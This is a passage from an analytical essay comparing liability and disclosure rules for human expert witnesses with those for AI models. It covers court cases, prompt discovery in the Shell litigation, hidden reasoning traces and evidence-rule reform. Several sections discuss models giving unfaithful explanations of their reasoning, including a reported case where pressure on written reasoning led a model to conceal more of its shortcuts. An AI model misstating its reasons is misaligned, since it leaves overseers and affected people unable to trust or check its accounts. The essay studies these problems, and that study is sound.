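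Austin's income from testifying fell from more than $220,000 a year to about $77,000. In *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*, Posner (2001) rejected his claim and thought lawyers had been rational to hire him less. Austin had relied on two articles that did not support him, and admitted that he had not discussed the question with other medical professionals. Posner also said that the surgeons on the disciplinary panel had questioned Austin far more effectively than lawyers usually question experts. This partly answers Hardwig, since the surgeons could judge the replies.

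Professional bodies can have their own biases. Every complaint the association had received was about an expert who testified against a doctor. The innocent explanation Posner found is that a surgeon accused of negligence has a strong motive to complain, while an expert on the patient's side has much less reason to report a colleague who defended the surgeon too eagerly. But testifying for patients is still riskier. Medical Economics' *Malpractice experts* reports that the American Medical Association and two other doctors' groups supported the association in court.

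Other evidence on lost work is thin. In *Brandner v. American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*, the trial court concluded that a one-year suspension would devastate a surgeon's income. In 2002, North Carolina's medical board revoked the licence of another surgeon, Gary Lustgarten, over his testimony, according to AAFS (2003). The neurosurgeons' association had already suspended him twice, apparently without ending his career as a witness. *Have stethoscope, will testify* reports that a court later overturned the board's ruling and that a further appeal was pending. Both surgeons faced formal complaints about their testimony, so their cases are little guide to what happens to experts whose errors nobody noticed.

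The chance of being caught matters as much as the penalty. Suppose an engineer gets an extra $50,000 of work a year by slanting her reports, and exposure would cost her what Austin lost, about $143,000 a year, for five years, or $715,000 in total. She gains financially from slanting unless her chance of exposure is above 7 per cent a year. An expert who doesn't know she is biased will not make this calculation, but fear of liability could still lead her to take precautions, such as asking not to be told which side has hired her.

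### Who answers for a model

Nobody can put a model under oath, fine it or strike it off a professional register, so any penalty has to fall on the developer that trained it, the deployer that offers it to customers, or the sponsor that relies on its output.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to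 someone who reasonably relies on it.

The chatbot's statement was about a fare policy, which Moffatt could compare with the airline's website. A similar claim over a false reason would be harder to win. Suppose the lender's model gives the applicant's low income as the reason for refusing her. She pays for a training course to get a better job, but the lender refuses her again because of her postcode. She might argue that the lender misled her, but she would have to show that the first explanation was false, which would take something like her lawyer's 4,000 test applications.

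The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Injured people must prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover being refused a loan, so an applicant could not use the directive to challenge a false explanation for the refusal.

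The newer directive may not cover all harmful advice either, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court, applying the older directive, rejected a claim by a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just bad information.

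American states have turned to consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety while its products caused harm. The states also object to its general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The article also reports that the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta.

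These suits concern what OpenAI told the public and the harm its product allegedly did. They do not depend on whether ChatGPT described its own reasoning accurately. The same kind of law might apply to unfaithful explanations if a developer advertised its model's chain of thought as a true record of how the model reached its answers.

Florida has also opened a criminal investigation over a university shooting whose perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT. The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, says the investigation rests on the theory that ChatGPT would face charges if it were a person. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave only factual answers available from public sources, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*.

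American credit law comes closest to requiring faithfulness. A lender that refuses credit must give its specific main reasons, and the official commentary on the rules says these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. An employer's false explanation for firing someone can help prove discrimination, because jurors who disbelieve it may infer that the employer is hiding a discriminatory motive.

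| Type of liability | Who can face it | What it punishes | Does it cover a false account of one's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | A witness | Knowing lies under oath | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the witness knew |
| English negligence claim | A hired expert | Careless work that harms the client | Only if the client loses by it |
| Professional discipline | A member or licence holder | Irresponsible testimony or withheld evidence | In principle, but it is hard to prove |
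| Negligent misrepresentation | Whoever is responsible for the statement | Careless falsehoods that others rely on | Possibly |
| EU product liability | Mainly the manufacturer | Defects that cause injury, property damage or data loss | Not by itself |
| State consumer protection suits | The company selling the product | Misleading claims about it | Perhaps, if the company vouches for the model's explanations |
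| US credit law | A lender | Missing or inaccurate reasons for refusing credit | Yes |

### Retraining and lost customers

A developer can retrain a model that gives false reasons, much as a professional body can discipline an expert. But the prospect of a penalty can make an expert careful before she does anything wrong, while retraining usually comes after somebody has found the fault. Retraining can correct only what the trainers can detect, and it can also make the problem worse. In the run that Google described in its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, pressure on a model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

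Developers care about losing customers, but customers can punish unfaithful explanations only if they can recognise them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that an explanation's plausibility is little guide to its faithfulness, so a developer that competes on how convincing its explanations are may gain little by making them more faithful. The person who receives the explanation may also not be the customer. A lender, for example, chooses the model, and may be happy with one that gives refused applicants respectable-sounding reasons. The market for expert witnesses is similar, because the side they testify against doesn't hire them.

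A model's reputation could be more useful than an expert's in one way. If researchers show that a particular version often misstates its reasons, the finding is relevant to everyone who uses that version, whereas Austin's testimony revealed little about other neurosurgeons. But developers replace models often, and a bad result for one version may not apply to the next.

Sponsors have longer-lasting reputations. An engineering firm that signs a model's report can lose clients or be sued under its own name. A draft US rule would also ordinarily require an expert to explain AI evidence in court, which would give opponents a person to hold responsible. These risks give the firm a reason to rerun the model with altered measurements before it signs, but a much weaker one if nobody outside the firm could ever obtain the prompt or run the same tests.

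## What outsiders are allowed to see

The refused applicant's lawyer needed the lender's prompt and a working copy of its model to test the lender's stated reason, but most applicants could get neither.

In a federal lawsuit, an opponent can see much of an expert's work, but not all of it. Her report must disclose her data and her pay, but since 2010 federal rules have protected most drafts of it and most of her correspondence with the lawyers who hired her. The committee behind that change explained that under the earlier, more open rules, experts had avoided putting anything in writing, and lawyers who could afford it had hired a second expert with whom they could talk freely. The protection doesn't cover facts the lawyers supplied that she considered, or assumptions they gave her that she relied on. If the town's lawyers told the bridge engineer to assume that the lorry was overloaded,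 and she did, the lorry's owner can find that out.

The table shows roughly what different outsiders can obtain. The column for opponents describes American federal courts, and the rest varies by country and profession.

| Record | Opponent in court | Regulator | Customer | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's data | Yes | Usually, during an investigation | Usually, if the customer hired the expert | What becomes public in court |
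| Expert's fees | Yes | Usually, during an investigation | Yes, if the customer pays them | What becomes public in court |
| Expert's drafts | Mostly not | Sometimes | Often | Only if someone shares them |
| Prompts | Sometimes, if they still exist | From firms it supervises | Its own | From court files or a source |
| Full reasoning trace | Perhaps, by court order | Perhaps, if it can compel the developer | With open-weight models, but often not otherwise | Same as a customer |
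| Weights | Very rarely, unless public | In the EU, it can request access to the model | Only if public | Only if public |
| Training data | Occasionally, under strict conditions | Some documentation | At most a public summary | At most a public summary |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and request access to the model. Litigants can also sometimes see more than the public. For instance, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement obtained the right to have their lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer.

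The lender is the customer in this table, and the woman it refused has fewer rights than any of the four unless she sues.

### The prompts behind Naomi Oreskes's report

The Connecticut order to produce an expert's AI prompts and the later ruling in favour of disclosure came from the same lawsuit. In 2021 the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and related companies, alleging that they had failed to prepare a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront for flooding and severe storms. Shell disputes this. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell's records showed the company had known.

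Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find potentially relevant documents among those Shell had handed over. According to ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), they also used GPT-4.5. Oreskes disclosed in her report that she had used AI, and listed some search terms. At her deposition in September 2025, she described the method as using "AI as a sieve". She said that she had read every document it found and that it had generated nothing in her report.

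A filter can still affect the conclusion. Suppose the files contain 200 documents where staff worry about flooding and 200 where engineers judge the terminal safe. If the filter finds 90 per cent of the documents expressing worry and 30 per cent of the reassuring ones, the historian reads 180 and 60 respectively. She could read all 240 carefully and honestly conclude that worry outnumbered reassurance by three to one. She would discard any irrelevant documents the filter had let through, but she could not recover the relevant ones it had left out. There is no evidence that this happened in New Haven, but Shell wanted the prompts so that it could check.

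In a December 2025 motion, Shell argued that without the AI prompts it could not properly cross-examine Oreskes, because it could not tell how the filtering had affected her opinions or whether the model had produced false information. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out CLF's three replies, all of which Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected on 18 May 2026.

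CLF first argued that an expert's prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish answered that an expert's methodology is open to discovery, and that narrowing down Shell's documents was part of Oreskes's methodology. CLF also argued that prompts were notes, and so were covered by an agreement between the parties that kept experts' notes, drafts and communications private. Farrish held that such an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block relevant evidence, and this one did not mention AI.

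Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and Shell already had them. Kaurov's sworn declaration had used the word "prompt", which gave Farrish a reason to doubt CLF's claim. ACEDS also objects that a language model has no separate mode for search terms. A researcher who uses a model to filter documents normally puts the term inside an instruction, such as to read a document and decide whether it discusses sea-level rise. Asking whether the document is mainly about sea-level rise could produce a much shorter list from the same search term.

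Farrish ordered CLF to revise its answers, without finding that any prompts had survived. If a diligent search turned up nothing, CLF had to say so in a signed response, and it could face sanctions if that proved untrue. CLF objected, and on 3 June District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold.

CLF's objections had some merit. According to Mayer Brown, CLF argued that the rules require experts to disclose only the facts or data they considered, not everything relevant to their methods. CLF also told the court that Oreskes had never considered the prompts in forming her opinions and that Shell had never served a formal request for them. Mayer Brown thought there was little precedent for the order and worried that parties would demand every discarded query. In Clark's *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (2026), Melissa Weberman of Arnold & Porter points out that some people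 use AI almost like Google, and that lawyers had never thought of Google searches as discoverable.

There is also a question of equal treatment. If Kaurov had sorted the documents by hand, the agreement would probably have protected any email in which Oreskes told him what to look for. But Shell could have asked both of them what criteria they used, and a person can usually remember a simple instruction better than a long series of revised prompts.

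Oliver overruled all of CLF's objections in November. According to Minerva26, he also found that the prompts should be disclosed because they were part of "the basis" for Oreskes's opinions. An expert's report must include that basis even if the other side never asks for it, so the dispute over formal requests now matters less.

Accounts differ on when the 13-page order was issued. Minerva26 gives signing dates of 6 and 11 November at the top of its article but 20 November in its timeline. *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026), from a campaigning website about the company, also gives 20 November, which is the more likely date. CLF has until 18 December to comply.

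CLF may have little to disclose. In August 2025 it said that no "experimental prompts" had been stored. That December, Kaurov stated in a declaration that he had used prompts and outputs "interactively" and had not kept a complete log, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). By June CLF said that no log existed in any form. ACEDS points out that Microsoft, whose cloud service Kaurov used, may keep prompts temporarily to detect abuse, so CLF may have to ask Microsoft for copies. If Microsoft has none either, the court could consider whether CLF should have preserved the prompts.

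Shell cannot repeat the filtering without the exact prompts. It can still search its own documents for reassuring ones that Oreskes missed and ask her about them at trial. That would test whether her conclusion is sound, though it would not show why she missed them. If the company's expert had done the filtering instead, an opponent might not have the full set of documents to search.

The ruling may also encourage lawyers to filter the documents themselves. Arnold & Porter says courts are likely to protect prompts written by lawyers because the prompts reveal legal strategy. A lawyer could run the searches and give the expert only the results. The other side would learn which documents the expert had received, but perhaps not how the lawyer had chosen them.

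### Declaring AI use in England

England may soon require experts to disclose some of this information. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that experts declare if AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports. The council's proposed standard is enough detail for the evidence "to be scrutinised and tested effectively", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

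The council decided against a similar general duty for lawyers who draft legal arguments, reasoning that they are already responsible for what they submit, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The distinction makes sense, because a judge can check a legal argument against the cited cases but often relies on an expert's judgment.

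The recommendations need changes to the court rules, but at a conference in November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the council's working group, urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately. She warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. In her view, the main danger is that experts will outsource their opinions and lose their independent judgment. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) also describes *Cornwall Council v M*, in which a social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to write assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it much weight.

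Smith expects a declaration to describe the expert's method and confirm that AI was suitable for the task, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. An opponent who knows neither the tool nor the prompts cannot rerun anything. With a declaration, the opponent would at least know to ask for them, which the lawyers in Houston had to work out for themselves.

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that the phrase "generated or influenced" might cover ordinary witnesses' routine preparation and research. Experts face the same uncertainty. An engineer who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar probably has nothing to declare, but one who asks it to list possible causes of a collapse has let it influence where she looks. Experts in English courts must already state the substance of their material instructions, including spoken ones.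 Requiring them to disclose what they asked an AI as well would fill a gap.

### A summary in place of the trace

Even a complete log of prompts and answers may leave out the model's reasoning trace, because the largest American developers do not show it in full. OpenAI hid the raw trace when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and gave users a summary written by a model. Google switched its Gemini models from full traces to summaries in May 2025. Anthropic showed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but introduced summaries with Claude 4, also in May 2025. It said then that only about 5 per cent of traces were long enough to need summarising, and that customers who wanted the full text could contact its sales team.

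OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give different reasons for limiting what users see of the trace. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the trace for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so the trace must not be trained to follow company policy. OpenAI did not want to show users that unfiltered text. Google presented its summaries as clearer and easier to use, but some developers complained that they had relied on the full traces to find faults. Anthropic says in its documentation that summaries help prevent misuse. One such misuse is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output.

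OpenAI's argument about monitoring resembles the case for protecting experts' drafts. An expert may stop writing things down if everything she writes can be used against her, and a developer that has to publish every trace will be tempted to train the model to write more presentable ones. Google's experience with Gemini 4 Argon shows that pressure on a trace can make it less informative. These are reasons not to train the trace to please its readers, but they do not rule out showing it in confidence to a court's expert or a regulator, provided nobody uses their reactions to train the model.

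Outsiders who see only a summary of the chain of thought can still run some tests. The refused applicant's lawyer can change her postcode and count the refusals, because he needs only the model's inputs and answers. But he can't cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it, as Lanham and colleagues did, unless the developer gives him an editable copy.

Hint tests still work, but their results become ambiguous. Let *f* be the share of full traces that mention a hint the model used, and *s* the share of those mentions that survive in the summary. If summaries never add a mention of their own, the share that an outsider sees is

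*o* = *f* × *s*

If a model mentions the hint in 60 per cent of its traces (*f*) and its summaries keep 50 per cent of those mentions (*s*), the outsider sees mentions in 30 per cent of cases. If a second model mentions the hint in 40 per cent of its traces and its summaries keep 90 per cent of those mentions, the outsider sees 36 per cent and wrongly concludes that the second model's reasoning is more faithful. Somebody has to compare the summaries with the full traces to separate the two effects.

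A summariser is a second model describing the first model's account of its reasoning, and it is likely to drop the details that matter most here. In a long trace about a loan, a single mention of the postcode may look unimportant beside several paragraphs on income and debt. The summariser may also tidy up the argument and so remove a contradiction between the trace and the final answer, like the one Li and colleagues found in the question about tonsil tissue.

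Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone who runs them can read the whole trace. Young could therefore test 12 of them without asking their developers. A lender that expects challenges to its decisions could choose such a model, store the exact version and let an opponent's expert run it. Outsiders would then have much better access to it than to most human decision-makers, though the full trace could still be unfaithful.

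### Source code in DNA cases

Courts have already had to decide whether a company's trade secrets can prevent a defendant from examining software that helped incriminate him. Crime laboratories use such software when a sample contains DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Juries may hear that this ratio is in the billions. Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to weigh an expert's opinion.

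In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on a program called TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted an independent expert to examine its source code, the instructions written by its programmers. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered only a restricted inspection, under which the expert could take handwritten notes and would owe $1 million for breaking the terms. The company said the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that a proper review would take years.

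The appeal court ordered access under a protective order, which lets an expert examine confidential material but forbids its wider release. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy but held that this did not outweigh the defendant's need to test the evidence. An earlier case gave good reason to think a review might find a problem. In 2016 a federal judge had ordered New York City's crime laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program, and a defence expert discovered that the program sometimes left data out of its calculations, a fact the laboratory had not made public.

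New York's highest court took a different view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). TrueAllele had calculated that DNA on an amplifier cord was 5.88 billion times more probable if John Wakefield had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Wakefield argued that he could not confront this evidence without the source code. The court upheld his murder conviction. Based on validation studies, it considered the program generally accepted among scientists, and it held that a defendant has no right to confront source code because code is not a witness. Mark Perlin, the program's main developer, had testified, so Wakefield's lawyers could question him. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand, but was troubled by how much of the evidence for the program came from people with a stake in it.

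The right to question Perlin had some value, but he could only describe the code as he understood it. *Pickett* let the defence look for errors he did not know about.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court applied the same approach to facial recognition, which police had used to identify a robbery suspect. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the system, including its error rates and how it worked.

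These precedents would help someone challenging a language model's decision, but source code would be less useful than it is for DNA software. A DNA program's code contains explicit rules, so a reader can find one that discards data. A language model's code mainly describes how to multiply its weights, and nobody could find a bias against a postcode by reading billions of numbers. The challenger would learn more from running the exact version that made the decision, with the original prompt and settings. The developer could allow this on its own computers without disclosing the weights, so trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for refusing reruns than it was for withholding TrueAllele's code. If the challenger also needed the full traces, a court could restrict them to a named expert, as in *Pickett*.

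### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give a few outside organisations the kind of access that courts rarely order. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit behind the tests of hard maths problems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

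OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a government that can force a bank to show its records and penalise it for refusing, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Wanting to keep that access could make METR more cautious in close cases, much as expert witnesses think of future clients. The limits on Anthropic's power over METR's reports reduce this risk, and Anthropic would find it hard to hide a refusal to renew access after a critical report.

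If their agreements allow it, such evaluators could run hint tests on full traces, measure how many mentions of the hint the summaries leave out, and publish both results for the version that customers use. Outsiders can't do this work themselves, but a journalist or regulator could use the results to judge how far to trust that version's summaries. The refused applicant would learn something about the model in general, but she could not ask METR to investigate her refusal. To investigate it, her lawyer would still need the lender's prompt and permission to run the model.

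## Testing the method instead of the stated reasons

Someone who can't get the prompt or run the model can still ask how often its answers are right. Medicine has long judged treatments this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. He argues that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine, measured accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Hospitals that insist on explainable software may therefore harm patients if the explainable version makes more mistakes.

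A plausible explanation can also lead doctors to use a harmful treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs against a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The doctors had sincerely reported why they prescribed the drugs, and they were right that irregular heartbeats were a warning sign. Cross-examining them would not have revealed that the drugs increased deaths, because no one knew this until researchers counted the deaths in each group.

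### Witnesses and processes

Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn make a similar argument about courts in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). Evidence law developed around witnesses, whom lawyers can question under oath. But much modern evidence, such as business records and laboratory results, comes from processes that run the same way many times. Its value depends on how reliable the process is, and questioning the person who presents the evidence may reveal little about that. A driver accused of speeding learns more from the camera's calibration records than from the officer who downloaded the photograph. Cheng and Nunn want the law to help parties examine and test the process.

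Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, compares machines more closely to witnesses. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), she argues that jurors who rely on a machine's claim need ways to judge the machine's credibility, because its design, inputs or operator may have caused an error. She suggests safeguards including standards for building and operating the machine, access before trial so that opponents can test it with other inputs, and sometimes a requirement for supporting evidence.

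A 2016 New York murder case shows why such safeguards matter. Two programs analysed DNA from under the victim's fingernails. TrueAllele's analysis gave no statistical support for a link to the defendant, Nick Hillary, who was later acquitted, while STRmix's result pointed to him. Each program had a detailed rationale for its calculations. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state's crime laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, which would have meant measuring how well it performed there on samples with known answers.

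Human experts can be tested the same way. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints from the same person. An examiner's explanation of which ridges agree doesn't reveal either error rate. However, the examiners knew they were in a study and may have been more careful than usual.

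Testing the method avoids the question of whether the stated reasons are faithful. A wrong answer counts as an error whether it came from haste, a bad theory or loyalty to a client. An outsider can also apply the same standard to an engineer and a model without deciding whether their explanations are comparable.

### How often a flagged girder is cracked

Suppose a company sells a model that reads ultrasound scans of bridge girders and flags those with fatigue cracks. The company says the model flags 95 per cent of cracked girders (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of sound ones (its specificity). A county uses it on 10,000 girders, of which 2 per cent are cracked (the base rate).

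| | Cracked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 flagged girders are cracked, or 16 per cent. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

A neighbouring county scans only girders that an inspector already suspects, and 30 per cent of those are cracked. The same model's flags are right 80 per cent of the time there. Engineers in both counties could correctly report the same sensitivity and specificity, even though the chance that a flag is right differs greatly between the two.

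The model's explanation for every flag is a bright line near a weld, the kind a crack would produce. That explanation may be faithful. A lawyer could remove the line from the scan, run the model again and find that it no longer flagged the girder, which would confirm that the line was the reason. But rust pits produce the same line, so the model gives the same explanation for the 190 correct flags and the 980 false alarms. To learn what proportion of the flags are correct, someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged girders by another method.

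The size of the validation study matters too. Suppose the company tested 100 sound girders and the model flagged none of them. A model that wrongly flags 3 per cent of sound girders would have about a 5 per cent chance of that result (0.97¹⁰⁰). With a 3 per cent false alarm rate, the first county would get 294 false alarms and 190 correct flags, so most flags would still be wrong.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

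English courts did not ask for figures like these when the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Its Horizon accounting software, built by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls, which the Post Office treated as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

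Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence a sub-postmaster would have needed to challenge that presumption.

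In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her Post Office branch in Surrey, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, the branch's accounting software. They also cross-examined Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who testified about the system. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

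A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that each month theft causes a real shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and a software error produces a false shortfall in a different one in 1,000. The software is right for 99.9 per cent of branches, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Prosecutors saw only the branches with reported shortfalls, so Horizon's overall reliability was the wrong figure to use.

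Many sub-postmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble. A count of complaints across all branches would have contradicted this, but each defendant could see only their own branch's accounts. In 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued together and obtained internal fault records, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

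The presumption was one cause, because it spared prosecutors from producing evidence that Horizon worked. Another was the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how to change it.

### Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it will help the jury and that it is based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party to show that each of these is more likely than not, because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

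The rule applies to a model's output when an expert relies on it, but it may not apply when no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

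Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate evidence, or show that it is what the party says it is, by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. But *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had used it in just two of them. The standard is also low, because a judge only has to find that a jury could reasonably accept the evidence as authentic.

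The committee therefore drafted Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it.

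By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the main argument in favour is that parties should not be able to avoid the safeguards for experts by presenting a machine's conclusion instead of an expert's. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

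Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) agreed, and also argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others worried that the rule would give parties a way to present AI evidence without an expert. Roth, who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Her reply is convincing, but a rule that describes how to present AI evidence without an expert may still make the practice more common.

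Another objection, raised in testimony for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), was that Rule 702 is worded for human experts and that machines need their own standards. The committee answered that a model's output would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

Speakers at the committee's meeting in May 2026 also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said that the problem had not appeared in court and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. A federal public defender said her colleagues were already encountering such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that uses those contents to infer relationships between people.

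The committee considered three revised versions. One always required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires advance notice to the other side.

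The draft note accompanying this version supports much of the case for testing methods. It allows that "convincing validation tests" could replace the expert. It tells judges to consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to it, and whether its output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing that it has a low error rate.

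The note does not tell judges to ask about the base rate. A court could therefore admit the girder model's flag based on its sensitivity and specificity, without telling jurors that five out of six flags are wrong. The requirement for similar circumstances might cover this, but only if someone raises it.

Furman also states that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined", which is why the committee thinks the rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. Furman's claim is right if cross-examination means questioning someone under oath who has something to lose, but a lawyer with access to a model can still question it by running it again. The draft note suggests that opponents might use inconsistencies in a system's earlier output.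 It still recommends warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University would apply the hearsay rule to AI statements after all. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin would treat ChatGPT's statement like one from an absent person, which the court would exclude unless an exception applied. That would close the gap quickly, but the exceptions were designed for human speakers and may not favour the models with the lowest error rates.

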